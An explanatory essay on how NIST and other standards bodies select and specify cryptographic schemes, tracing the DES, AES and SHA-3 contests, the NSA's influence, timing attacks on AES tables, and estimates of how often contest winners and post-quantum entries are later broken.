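# How standards bodies turn published cryptography into deployed guarantees, and what alignment methods would need

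## What a standards body adds to a published scheme

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret, detect tampering and confirm who sent a message. Researchers publish new methods, usually called schemes, in journals and conference proceedings, and most go no further than publication. The schemes that protect bank transfers, web pages and phone calls have typically passed through a standards body, an organisation that picks a scheme, specifies it in enough detail for separate developers to build compatible products, and sometimes requires people to use it.

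The United States government began standardizing cryptography in public in 1973, when the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started work on the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It published the standard in January 1977, according to NIST's *The Cornerstone of Cybersecurity*. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) recounts that by the early 1990s banks relied on DES for customers' card PINs. Smid led the NIST work on DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which supplies most of the examples below.

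### What a paper supplies

A primitive is an algorithm that engineers use as a building block for larger systems. A block cipher is a primitive that scrambles a fixed-length block of data under a secret key, so that anyone who holds the key can unscramble it. A hash function is a primitive that condenses data of any length into a short string, and nobody should be able to find two inputs that give the same string. A protocol is a set of rules by which two or more machines use primitives together. For example, a browser and a server use TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, to agree on a key, check the server's identity and then encrypt what they send, often with the block cipher AES.

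A good paper on a primitive contains the algorithm and a security definition, which is a precise statement of what an attacker may do and what must stay impossible for them. For a block cipher the usual definition takes the form of a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads the attacker gets access to the cipher under a random key, and on tails to a random permutation, meaning a reshuffling of all possible blocks with no structure in it. The attacker submits any blocks they like, looks at the results and guesses which of the two they have. Cryptographers measure success by the attacker's advantage:

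advantage = | Pr(attacker answers "cipher", given the cipher) − Pr(attacker answers "cipher", given the permutation) |

An attacker can always try keys one by one. If the key has k bits, trying t of them gives an advantage of about t/2^k, and no design can prevent that. Designers hope that no other attack does much better.

A scheme's security level is the work that the best known attack needs, in powers of two, so 128-bit security means about 2^128 operations. DES has a 56-bit key and can be broken in at most 2^56 trials, which NIST calls trivial for present computers. A machine that could run all of those trials in one second would still need about 150 trillion years for 2^128. Key length sets only an upper limit on the security level. Smid estimates the strength of Triple DES, which applies DES three times, at about 80 bits with two separate keys (112 bits of key) and about 112 bits with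 three (168 bits).

The paper also has to argue that the scheme meets its definition. Sometimes the argument is a reduction proof, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could break something else that cryptographers already trust. Practical block ciphers have no such proof, so their designers report which attacks they tried and how far each one got. In its published account of its procedure, NIST (2016) asks designers for proofs but does not require them. Its reason is that a proof depends on assumptions about the scheme's components and on a specific model of the attacker, so reviewers have to check whether the model fits as well as whether the proof is correct.

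### What a paper leaves undone

Suppose a paper does all of this well. An engineer who wants to use the scheme still has several problems.

There are usually several schemes of similar quality, but two machines can communicate only if they have the same one. In 2000, NIST's contest to choose AES had five finalists and, according to Smid, no clear winner. Some participants wanted NIST to approve more than one, so that products would already contain a replacement if attackers broke the first. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) explains why the selection team chose only one. Approving several would have raised costs, made it harder for products to work together and exposed manufacturers to more patent claims, and the team thought that older approved ciphers such as Triple DES already gave some insurance.

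A standards body also fixes the parameters. The winner, Rijndael, is a family of ciphers by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen that allows more block sizes and key lengths than users need. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) keeps one block size, 128 bits, and three key lengths, 128, 192 and 256 bits, with 10, 12 and 14 rounds of scrambling respectively.

The exact position of every byte matters too. AES works on a square of sixteen bytes, which the standard fills column by column: input byte r + 4c goes into row r, column c. A cipher that filled the square row by row throughout would be just as strong, but other products could not decrypt its messages. To help catch such mistakes, NIST prints a worked example with a sample key and the state of the square after each operation, and keeps a larger set of test values online. It counts any implementation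 that gives the same output for the same input as equivalent, so engineers can rearrange the computation for speed. The standard itself contained a mistake in its description of one decryption step, which the 2023 update corrected more than twenty-one years after publication.

AES by itself encrypts only sixteen bytes, so users also need a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher to longer data. NIST specifies these modes in separate documents and requires AES users to pick an approved one. Users also need permission to use the cipher. NIST wanted anyone in the world to be able to use it without royalties, and its contest rules require winning designers to give up their intellectual property claims.

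Finally, a paper does not oblige anyone to follow it, and it has no expiry date. A journal may retract a fraudulent article, but it does not retract a sound one when faster computers make its key length too short.

### Who does the work

Staff at NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, write its cryptographic standards. Outsiders take part by submitting algorithms, attacking other people's, commenting on drafts and visiting as guest researchers. Under the 2016 procedure, a new standard must be open for comment for at least 90 days, and NIST must answer the comments publicly. There is no vote, and NIST makes the final decision on content.

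The law also requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects government communications and breaks those of others. Technical staff from NIST and the NSA meet monthly, and NIST acknowledges that the two agencies' missions may conflict. NIST wrote the procedure down because 2013 press reports, based on leaked classified documents, had shaken confidence in its standards, according to its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. The most serious doubts concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator suspected of having a backdoor, a weakness that only someone who holds a secret about how the scheme was made can use.

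Some NIST documents are more binding than others. The Secretary of Commerce must approve Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). The Special Publications of the 800 series give guidance, often on how to use the primitives that a FIPS specifies. NIST issues them itself after a comment period of at least 30 days.

NIST describes the FIPS series as mandatory for federal systems outside national security, and according to its *FIPS General Information*, an act of 2002 removed agencies' power to waive a mandatory FIPS. The same act extends the duty to government contractors, but according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, some FIPS are not mandatory and the reader must check each one's applicability clause. Under the clause in the AES standard, agencies "may" use the cipher once they have decided that encryption is appropriate, and may use other methods that NIST has approved. Together, these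 texts seem to mean that an agency that encrypts must choose a method from NIST's list. Private firms may ignore the list, though many follow it, partly because a government-approved algorithm lets them claim due diligence.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, works differently. It has no formal membership, and people join its mailing lists and meetings as individuals. Working groups draft protocols until their chairs judge that there is "rough consensus", which depends on whether objections have been answered, not on a count of votes. A steering group then approves the text. The IETF publishes the results in a document series called RFCs, which also includes informational papers that are not standards. RFCs have no legal force, but a company that ignores an IETF standard may find that its software cannot connect to anyone else's.

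Working groups often lack the expertise to judge a new primitive, so they can consult the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), part of the IETF's sister organisation for research, the IRTF. Its charter, on the IRTF's *Crypto Forum Research Group* page, describes a bridge between theory and practice, open to anyone who wants to take part. The CFRG reviews cryptographic mechanisms, advises working groups and publishes informational RFCs. It cannot issue standards, so a scheme it specifies still needs a working group to adopt it.

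Mobile network standards come from 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations from Europe, North America and Asia. Its participants are mostly delegates of member companies: network operators, equipment makers and chip makers. They seek consensus and can vote if they don't reach it. The partner organisations then reissue 3GPP's specifications as regional standards. Companies follow the specifications, which are not themselves law, because purchasing contracts and, in some countries, regulators require it, and because any phone needs to work on any network. For new algorithms, 3GPP relies largely on ETSI SAGE, a group of experts at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

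Standards bodies draw on one another's work. NIST staff take part in IETF working groups as individuals, and under federal policy, agencies are to prefer voluntary consensus standards to government-only ones where they can. NIST also offers its primitives to other organisations. AES is in an international ISO/IEC standard and is the preferred cipher for Wi-Fi, and the IETF made it mandatory to implement in TLS 1.2.

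### From requirement to retirement

NIST's procedure runs from identifying a need to withdrawing a standard. With the testing and compulsion that follow publication, the conversion of a published scheme has eight steps:

1. Requirement. The body states what the scheme must do, against what kind of attacker and on what equipment.
2. Candidates. Designers submit schemes, or the body collects ones that already exist.
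3. Public attack. Outside cryptographers try to break the candidates and publish what they find.
4. Choice. The body selects one scheme, or a few, and gives its reasons.
5. Specification. Editors fix the parameters, the byte order and the test values in a text exact enough for independent teams to build versions that work together.
6. Testing. Independent testers check that a product conforms, a process called validation that ends in a certificate.
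7. Compulsion. A law, a purchasing rule or another standard requires the scheme.
8. Retirement. The body restricts the scheme and eventually withdraws it.

These steps don't follow a strict order. Public attack continues for as long as anyone uses the scheme, and many standards never become compulsory in any meaningful sense.

Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through these steps. NIST announced in January 1997 that it wanted a successor to DES, and in September it called for block ciphers with 128-bit blocks and three key lengths. It received twenty-one submissions, fifteen of them complete. Cryptographers attacked the complete submissions over two rounds and three conferences, and on October 2, 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, in large part because it ran consistently well on hardware from desktop processors to smart cards. NIST released a draft for comment in February 2001,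 published the standard on November 26, and put it into effect six months later. The first validated implementation came within four months of publication, and by 2020 NIST's *AES Development* reported more than 5,700. Federal rules and protocols such as TLS required the use of AES. In 2003 the NSA's side of government accepted it for classified information, which went beyond what NIST had planned. DES lost its last approval in May 2005, but AES remains in force, and after a review NIST reissued the standard in 2023 with its technical content unchanged.

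### What "guarantee" means

The guarantee people speak of at the end of this process is conditional. For AES with a 128-bit key, it means roughly that an attacker needs about 2^128 operations to recover the key, as long as nobody knows a better attack, the product implements the cipher correctly, and encryption is turned on.

The condition about attacks covers only those publicly known today. Smid remarks that a cipher can be tested against known attacks, but that unknown attacks or new variations often defeat promising designs. NIST has therefore committed to re-evaluating AES every five years, and sooner if anyone finds a mathematical weakness.

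An implementation can reproduce every test value that NIST publishes and still leak its key if its running time depends on the key, because an attacker can measure that time. The AES standard mentions such attacks, including ones that exploit a processor's memory cache, but leaves protection against them outside its scope. NIST's validation programme does take them into account. The key must also be properly random, which another NIST publication covers.

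A standard can make encryption mandatory to implement, meaning products must include it, without making it mandatory to use, so operators may leave it off. TLS 1.2 makes AES mandatory only to implement. The AES standard lets each agency decide, under federal policy, when encryption is appropriate, so an agency can store a file as plain text without breaching that standard if it decides the file does not need encrypting.

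## Choosing by public contest: DES, AES and SHA-3

The first four of those steps, from requirement to choice, determine which design everyone else will have to use. NIST and its predecessor NBS have opened these steps to public submissions several times. The contests for DES, AES and the hash standard SHA-3 have the longest records, and they differ mainly in how much outsiders could see and how early.

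| | DES | AES | SHA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for designs | May 1973, repeated August 1974 | September 1997 | November 2007 |
| Field | One serious candidate | 15, then 5, then 1 | 51, then 14, then 5, then 1 |
| Public attack | After NBS had its candidate | Before the choice | Before the choice |
| Choice | March 1975 (published for comment) | October 2000 | October 2012 |
| Standard | January 1977 | November 2001 | August 2015 |

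### DES: a design with secret reasons

NBS published its call in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. It asked for a completely specified algorithm that stayed secure even if attackers knew everything except the key, and that manufacturers could build cheaply into electronic devices, but it named no key length. NBS received nothing suitable in 1973, so it tried again the next year, and IBM submitted a cipher developed from its earlier cipher, Lucifer. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024), a sceptical survey by a cryptographer who has entered several contests and organised one, reports that NBS disallowed most of the submissions. The public therefore never had several designs to compare.

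NBS had asked the NSA for help, and accounts of what the agency did conflict. Walter Tuchman, who led the product at IBM, said in 1978 that IBM had developed the algorithm alone and that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said much the same in 1979, citing a Senate report. Bernstein contrasts these statements with an internal NSA history that the agency released in stages from 2008, after declassification requests. According to that history, the NSA was disappointed by the response to the 1973 call and had begun work on its own cipher. The agency then learned of Tuchman's project, gave him a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly. NSA staff helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. They also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56.

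Bernstein concludes that the NSA wanted a cipher weak enough for it to break. According to the historian, the agency debated whether a public standard could resist everything short of a massive search, yet still be broken by very expensive techniques. That doesn't quite prove what the agency decided, but the push for 48 bits fits Bernstein's reading well.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, objected that 56 bits was too short. At an NBS workshop in 1976, Diffie proposed changing the key schedule, the part of the cipher that derives a separate subkey for each round, so that DES could take a longer key. As Bernstein recounts, representatives of Collins Radio and Motorola replied that DES was already close to the largest design that would fit on a chip, and that a longer key might delay products by one or two years. NBS kept 56 bits. In 1977 Diffie and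 Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that would try all 2^56 keys in about 20 hours. They put its price at about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, settled the argument in July 1998. It spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. At that rate, trying every possible key would take about nine days for DES, under an hour for a cipher with 48-bit keys, and about six and a half years for one with 64-bit keys.

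Critics also worried about the S-boxes, eight small lookup tables that each replace six bits with four. They are the only nonlinear part of DES, and without them an attacker could find the key by solving a set of linear equations. IBM and the NSA did not explain how they had chosen the entries, so some people suspected a backdoor.

An explanation began to emerge around 1990, when Biham and Shamir published a new attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the cipher. Each round mixes in its subkey by XOR, which flips a bit wherever the subkey has a 1. Both messages get the same flips, so the difference between them reaches the S-boxes unchanged, and the attacker knows it without knowing the key. An S-box turns some input differences into particular output differences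 more often than chance would. The attacker chains the likely ones together across the rounds, then counts which subkey values agree with the results. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC, and their attack was faster than exhaustive search on versions with up to fifteen rounds, one fewer than the full cipher.

Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team that designed DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had built in safeguards against the differential attack from the beginning. As a result, he wrote, the attack needs more than 10^15 bytes of text chosen by the attacker, which agrees with the 2^47 chosen eight-byte blocks that Nechvatal and colleagues give. IBM had kept its design reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the technique.

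The critics were right about the key and, as far as anyone has shown, wrong about the S-boxes. Outsiders could check the first criticism by working out how much computation it would take to search 2^56 keys. They couldn't check the second, because they had no way to tell whether the S-boxes had been tuned to resist a secret attack or to permit it.

The AES entrants avoided unexplained S-boxes. Serpent's designers generated their S-boxes from those of DES by a fixed procedure, and IBM's team did something similar for its new cipher, MARS. Rijndael's S-box comes from a short mathematical formula, and its designers said that NIST could replace it if anyone suspected a trapdoor. RC6 has no S-boxes.

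### AES: fifteen candidates and two rounds of attack

NIST began the AES process with a public debate about its draft requirements. A workshop in April 1997 helped to settle the three key lengths, according to NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement*, and almost all the participants agreed that the cipher should be royalty-free. Even the shortest key length, 128 bits, allows 2^72 times as many keys as DES. The formal call in September listed security as the first criterion, followed by cost (speed, memory and licensing) and then characteristics such as simplicity and suitability for both hardware and software.

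Ten of the fifteen accepted candidates came from outside the United States, including from Norway and Costa Rica. Each team had to submit a full description and working code in two programming languages, which NIST passed on to reviewers. Bernstein counts five of the fifteen as publicly broken within twelve months. Nearly 200 people met in Rome in March 1999 to discuss the results (Dworkin 1999), and in August NIST cut the field to five: MARS, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen designed Serpent, and Bruce Schneier and five colleagues designed Twofish.

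In the second round, NIST received 136 sets of public comments besides the papers for its third conference. The NSA also contributed, this time openly. In *Hardware Performance Simulations of Round 2 Advanced Encryption Standard Algorithms*, Weeks, Bean and colleagues simulated all five finalists as chips. The agency's report became public in May 2000, several months before NIST made its choice.

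Cryptographers found no attack on any complete finalist, only on versions with fewer rounds. The gap between the rounds attacked and the rounds specified gave a rough safety margin. For Rijndael with a 128-bit key, attacks reached 7 of 10 rounds, although the 7-round attack needed the encryptions of almost every possible message block. With a 256-bit key, they reached 9 of 14 rounds if the attacker could also obtain encryptions under related keys. For Serpent, they reached at most 9 of 32 rounds. NIST called Rijndael's margin "adequate" and Serpent's "high".

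Rijndael won all the same, on its all-round performance. These figures come from studies that Nechvatal and colleagues compiled:

| Measure | Rijndael | Serpent |
|---|---|---|
| Smart card: key setup and one block, processor cycles | 35,000 | 219,000 |
| Smart card: working memory, bytes | 66 | 164 |
| 32-bit smart card chip: one block, cycles | 7,086 | 15,687 |
| NSA simulation, basic circuit, megabits per second | 443 | 202 |
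| NSA simulation, fully pipelined circuit, megabits per second | 5,163 | 8,030 |

Serpent was generally the slowest AES finalist in software, but its simple rounds made it the fastest in pipelined circuits, which work on many blocks at once, each at a different stage.

Bernstein thinks NIST handled the speed comparison badly. The measurements largely reflected the programmer's skill. One report gave Rijndael 1,276 cycles per block on a Pentium processor, and another gave it 320. Serpent's figure fell from 1,800 to 800 after Dag Arne Osvik wrote better code. NIST declined to list the fastest Serpent programs because automatic searches had taken 1,000 hours to find them, and it doubted that they would carry over to other machines. Bernstein replies that a few dozen computers could do that much searching in a day, a trivial amount of computing for a cipher that the whole world will run.

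Bernstein also objects that NIST compared ciphers with very different security margins. Biham, one of Serpent's designers, had published speeds for versions cut to the fewest rounds he considered safe. Serpent (17 rounds) took 956 cycles and Rijndael (8 rounds) took 1,021. Bernstein acknowledges that later, faster programs put Rijndael ahead again even on this measure, but the gap was much narrower than between the full ciphers.

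NIST had reasons not to rely on the security margin. Counting attacked rounds favours designs that have received less scrutiny or are so novel that nobody yet knows how to attack them. Rounds also aren't comparable across ciphers, since a Rijndael round changes the whole block and a Twofish round changes half of it. Some commenters wanted NIST to set the number of rounds at twice the number attacked, which would have given Rijndael with a 128-bit key 14 rounds and made it about 40% slower. NIST refused to change any entry because reviewers would have had to repeat much of the performance work, the commenters disagreed about how many rounds to add, and Rijndael's designers were satisfied with the existing number.

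The team also considered a scoring formula but dropped it because people disagreed about the weights. Security remained the team's foremost concern, but it admitted that estimating the security of an unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork". I suspect this uncertainty explains the result more than any preference for speed does.

NIST had no firm way to rank the five unbroken AES finalists on security, its most important criterion, so the criteria it could measure largely decided the choice. Rijndael, the winner, had a thinner security margin than some of the other finalists, but this has done no publicly known harm so far, since nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

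One of NIST's published findings was wrong. Nechvatal and colleagues sorted the finalists' basic operations by how hard they are to protect against attackers who measure a device's running time or power use, and described table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". Rijndael's designers had made the same claim. The claim is true only if every table entry takes the same time to read. But most processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so some entries take less time to read than others.

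Fast Rijndael software leaks its key through table lookups. In the first round, it reads a table at a position given by a message byte XORed with a key byte. An attacker who knows the message and can tell from timing which part of the table the program read learns several bits of that key byte. Bernstein recovered a complete AES key in 2005 by timing a server's replies. Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer soon extracted the key of an encrypted Linux disk from 65 milliseconds of measurements. Extra rounds would not have prevented these attacks, because the leak happens in the first round.

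Before NIST chose Rijndael, Paul Kocher, who introduced timing attacks in 1996, had warned in print that cache behaviour could expose ciphers that use tables. NIST's error in treating table lookups as safe from timing attacks helped Rijndael, because NIST gave ease of defence against these attacks as one reason for choosing it. NIST put Serpent in the same favourable class, but the usual way to program Serpent avoids the problem by replacing the tables with plain logical operations. Processor makers later solved much of the problem for AES by adding instructions that compute its rounds without tables, but machines that lack them still need slower or more careful software.

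### SHA-3: the cost of one requirement

NIST called the third contest because an attack on SHA-1, then the most common hash function, had caused alarm. In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang showed that attackers could find collisions in SHA-1, meaning pairs of inputs with the same hash, with less work than it was designed to require. NIST recounts that the cryptographic community urged it to hold another competition. Many feared that SHA-2, the newer family NIST had built along similar lines, would prove vulnerable too.

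NIST published draft requirements for comment in January 2007 and the final call in November. It received 64 entries by the deadline in October 2008 and accepted 51. It narrowed these to 14 in July 2009 and to five in December 2010: BLAKE, Grøstl, JH, Keccak and Skein. In October 2012 it chose Keccak, by Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche. Daemen was also one of Rijndael's two designers.

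By then the alarm had faded, because SHA-2 had held up. Schneier, who had helped design Skein, said shortly before the announcement that he hoped NIST would choose nobody. NIST's reasons for picking Keccak reflect this change. Bernstein quotes NIST as saying that Keccak performed exceptionally well in areas where SHA-2 did not, and that it rested on completely different principles, so an attack on one would be unlikely to work on the other.

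The trouble came from NIST's requirement that the new function be at least as strong as SHA-2 but significantly more efficient. In a hash function with an n-bit output, finding a collision should take about 2^(n/2) operations, the best any such function can offer. Finding a preimage, an input that produces a given output, should take about 2^n. The 512-bit version of each entry therefore had to resist preimage attacks of up to 2^512 operations.

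That requirement slows Keccak down. Keccak keeps an internal state of 1,600 bits, divided into the rate, which takes in message bits, and the capacity, which takes in none directly. The function mixes in a piece of the message as long as the rate, scrambles the whole state, and repeats until the message runs out. A general attack on this construction takes about 2^(c/2) operations, where c is the capacity, so resistance up to 2^512 needs a capacity of 1,024 bits, which leaves a rate of only 576. With half that capacity, the function would take in 1,088 bits per scramble and run almost twice as fast on long messages.

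Bernstein calls the 2^512 level useless, and the arithmetic supports him. No conceivable computer could perform even 2^256 operations, and an attacker can find collisions in any 512-bit hash with about that many anyway. He has some stake in the matter, because he entered a function of his own, CubeHash, which NIST dropped after the second round. Still, NIST itself came round to a similar view. In August 2013 its staff proposed to cut the capacity:

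| Function | Message bits per scramble | Preimage work | Collision work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-256 as submitted | 1,088 | 2^256 | 2^128 |
| SHA3-256 as proposed in 2013 | 1,344 | 2^128 | 2^128 |
| SHA3-512 as submitted | 576 | 2^512 | 2^256 |
| SHA3-512 as proposed in 2013 | 1,088 | 2^256 | 2^256 |

Keccak's designers supported the change, which would have given the function the same security level against both kinds of attack and made it faster for every user.

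In 2013, a few weeks after NIST proposed lowering the stated security level of an algorithm that the public had already finished examining, press reports accused the NSA of working to weaken cryptographic standards. Some critics suspected sabotage. Others objected that engineers who pick a 256-bit hash expect 256-bit preimage resistance and may have designed their systems around it. Schneier thought that NIST had acted in good faith and that the new parameters were the better trade-off, but he wanted the original ones back because people would not trust the result otherwise. NIST gave way in November, and in August 2015 it published SHA-3 with the original capacities for the four functions meant to replace SHA-2.

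It also standardised two new functions, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, whose output can be any length. These use the smaller capacities proposed in 2013. Few people objected, probably because nobody expected the new functions to match an older function's security level.

Adoption of SHA-3 has been slow. SHA-2 remains the usual choice for digital signatures and certificates, and the standard cipher suites of TLS 1.3 use it too. No one has broken SHA-2, and many processors have instructions that speed it up. Bernstein blames part of the delay on SHA-3's slowness and warns that some applications may use something weaker instead, or nothing. The cryptocurrency Ethereum adopted Keccak before NIST had finished the standard. NIST then added a few bits to the end of each message to keep its different functions apart, so Ethereum's hashes don't match those of SHA3-256.

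Keccak is now used more widely because the main post-quantum standards that NIST published in 2024, for key exchange and signatures, call SHA-3 functions internally. A browser that sets up a connection with the new key exchange therefore runs Keccak. Much of that hashing goes through SHAKE128, so the parameters that caused the 2013 dispute may well end up being used more than the ones that replaced them.

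### Where openness helps, and where it runs out

A cryptographer who breaks someone else's cipher usually gets a paper out of it, and in a contest can also eliminate a rival. Members of the Twofish team published the attacks that broke the most rounds of Rijndael, and they also attacked reduced-round versions of MARS and Serpent. They studied their own cipher too, and withdrew an attack they had reported on it after finding that it did not work. In 1975, NBS had no comparable supply of attackers. It had IBM's staff, who wanted their design to succeed, and the NSA, which had an interest in reading other people's messages.

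Publishing reasons also helps, but more slowly. NIST published its claim about table lookups and the argument for it, so others could show that the claim was false. In 2013, outsiders could see which SHA-3 parameters NIST wanted to change. For DES, the public waited seventeen years after the standard for Coppersmith's account of the S-boxes, and more than thirty for the NSA's own account of the compromise on key length.

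Neither mechanism creates more cryptanalysts. Bernstein points out that a contest attracts attention to its candidates but also brings many of them into existence, so each design may get no more scrutiny than it would have otherwise. Comments on the AES finalists closed about nine months after their selection. NESSIE, a European project then evaluating ciphers, told NIST that the effort spent on the five finalists was very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM had put into DES. SHA-3 began with more than three times as many candidates as AES, and NIST conceded that the winner had received a little less analysis in depth than BLAKE, Grøstl or Skein.

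A contest also affects which problems cryptographers examine. They spent two years on the mathematics of the AES candidates, while the statement about the timing of table lookups went uncorrected through two rounds of comments and three conferences. An attack on nine rounds of a rival's cipher could change the ranking, but correcting that statement would have affected several finalists at once and given nobody much of an advantage, which is perhaps why no one pressed the point.

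Delay is the obvious remedy. When Bernstein organised CAESAR, a contest for ciphers that both encrypt data and detect tampering, he planned for five years, but it ran for six because designers and cryptanalysts kept asking for more time. Meanwhile, users keep the old scheme. During the AES contest, that meant DES, which anyone with $250,000 could break from 1998, or the much slower Triple DES.

More time does little to fix a badly written requirement, because an entrant who thinks a rule is foolish still has to meet it or risk elimination. The time to challenge requirements is before the call for submissions, but doing so has had mixed results. The 1997 AES workshop settled key lengths and royalties well enough that neither caused trouble afterwards. The preimage rule for SHA-3 also went through public comment, but in early 2007 hardly anyone had studied designs like Keccak, in which raising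 the capacity directly lowers the speed, so few people could have foreseen how much the rule would slow such designs.

Once analysis has begun, a requirement is hard to change even when everyone can see the problem. NIST refused to change the AES entries for that reason, and it lost trust when it tried to adjust Keccak. With SHAKE, it came closest to a way around this by leaving the promised functions unchanged and offering the better parameters under a new name.

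Safety margins suffer mainly because the calls for submissions do not require them. NIST asked for a minimum security level and for speed, but not for a minimum margin. Designers saw Serpent, with more than twice the rounds it seemed to need, lose to a faster cipher. Bernstein says that, having learned from this, he gave his own cipher Salsa20 twenty rounds when nobody could break eight, and did not dare use more. The European eSTREAM contest then selected a version with twelve. He suggests imagining a contest that requires every cipher to have twice as many rounds as it appears to need, which would prevent most later breaks but halve the speed. He expects his colleagues to resist the idea, because ciphers with such large margins would leave them fewer attacks to publish.

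## How often selected schemes are later broken

Contests select schemes that nobody has publicly broken, but some of those schemes turn out to be breakable. In 2008 the eSTREAM committee included the cipher F-FCSR in its final portfolio of eight, then removed it five months later, after cryptanalysts had broken it using 13 megabytes of its output. MD5, a hash function from 1992, had no publicly known collisions for twelve years. By 2010 the makers of the Flame malware were exploiting MD5 collisions with a variant of the attack that no outside researcher had seen. Selection therefore lets some bad schemes through, and it should be possible to estimate how many.

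### A model of the filter

Bernstein starts from p(M), the probability that someone publishes a break within M months of a scheme's proposal. As M grows, p(M) rises towards a limit, p(∞), which stands for the probability that the scheme is breakable at all. Suppose a contest waits 36 months, discards every entry that has fallen, and picks a winner at random from the rest. Each entry then has

- probability p(36) of falling in time,
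- probability p(∞) − p(36) of being breakable while nobody has yet published a break, and
- probability 1 − p(∞) of being secure.

Entries that fall in time can't win, so the winner is breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

Bernstein gives an example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 proposals, cryptanalysts break 100 within 36 months and 10 more between months 36 and 180. Of the 900 schemes that survive the first 36 months, at least 10 are later broken, and more could be broken after month 180. The risk that a scheme unbroken at 36 months is later broken is therefore at least 10/900, or about 1.1%. He notes that cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance that a user picks a weak key, yet don't obviously worry about a 1% chance that the whole scheme is weak.

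The number of late breaks affects the result much more than the number of early ones. If 500 of the 1,000 proposals had been broken early instead of 100, with the same 10 broken later, the risk would have risen only to 2%.

Bernstein assumes that breaks of different schemes are independent, that contests don't attract weaker entries than cryptographers would otherwise propose, and that the public eventually finds every attack that a real attacker will find. He calls the last assumption optimistic. But p(∞) may overstate the danger, since it includes attacks that nobody would find for ten thousand years. Ordinary statistics can't determine its value. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual tool for estimating how long things last from incomplete records, keeps its curve flat after the last recorded failure, so it would assign the oldest unbroken scheme no risk.

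Real contests also tend to prefer faster schemes rather than pick at random, so Bernstein divides proposals into a faster half and a slower half. If a contest has several fast entries, at least one will probably survive 36 months, so the winner's risk is roughly the risk for fast schemes alone. In the example, suppose the 100 early breaks were split evenly between the halves, leaving 450 schemes in each, but 8 of the 10 late breaks were of fast schemes. A fast winner would then be breakable with probability at least 8/450 (1.8%), and a slow one with probability at least 2/450 (0.4%). It is a reasonable guess that fast schemes fail more often, because the easiest way to make a scheme faster is to cut its rounds or key size, but Bernstein doesn't claim to know that they do.

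### The post-quantum entries

NIST's post-quantum project has had enough entries and breaks to replace the invented numbers with real ones. A large quantum computer could break the public-key schemes that most of the internet uses, including RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In December 2016 NIST called for replacement digital signature schemes and key-encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs). A KEM lets two machines agree on a secret key.

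| Date | What NIST did |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Accepted 69 entries |
| January 2019 | Advanced 26 candidates to round 2 |
| July 2020 | Advanced 15 to round 3, including 7 finalists |
| July 2022 | Chose 4 to standardise and kept 4 KEMs for round 4 |
| August 2024 | Published its first three standards |
| March 2025 | Chose a fifth scheme, HQC, from round 4 |

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, reviewed the attacks published up to November 1, 2023 on all 69 entries. He counted an entry as broken if its smallest parameter set was known to be easier to break than AES-128, the minimum strength NIST had asked for. NIST estimates that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^143 elementary logic operations, or gates. Where it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the entry as unbroken.

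| Group | Entries | Broken by November 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Entries still unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Entries that NIST advanced to round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The last group has 28 members rather than the 26 on NIST's list because Bernstein split merged candidates back into the original entries and left out two that he treated as new designs.

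The 25% comes from applying his formula to real data, with the end of round 1 in place of month 36: (33 − 21) / (69 − 21). The papers he cites also allow an estimate at month 36 itself. By then 31 entries had been broken and 38 had not. Cryptanalysts broke two of those 38, Rainbow and SIKE, in the next three years, so the risk is at least 2/38, or about 5%. It rises to about 8% if NTS-KEM, whose break was published around month 36, also counts as a late failure.

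Most of these breaks were severe. For 20 of the 33, cryptanalysts either ran the attack or described one that takes almost no computation. One attack forged WalnutDSA signatures in under a second. For the other 13, they estimated the work required, from 2^35 operations for Lepton to 2^121 for EMBLEM. None of the breaks needed a quantum computer.

### Testing the figures

Counting only the smallest parameters makes the failure rate look higher, since a larger version of the same design might survive. Some of the estimates are also close to the line. Bernstein put EMBLEM's attack cost at no more than 2^136, only seven bits below it, and he says a more precise calculation might reverse the verdict. If we drop the 13 estimates and count only the 20 practical breaks, the rates fall to 29% of all entries, 13% of those that had survived round 1, and 14% of those that NIST advanced. The last two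 rates are still high for schemes that had already been through a year of public attack.

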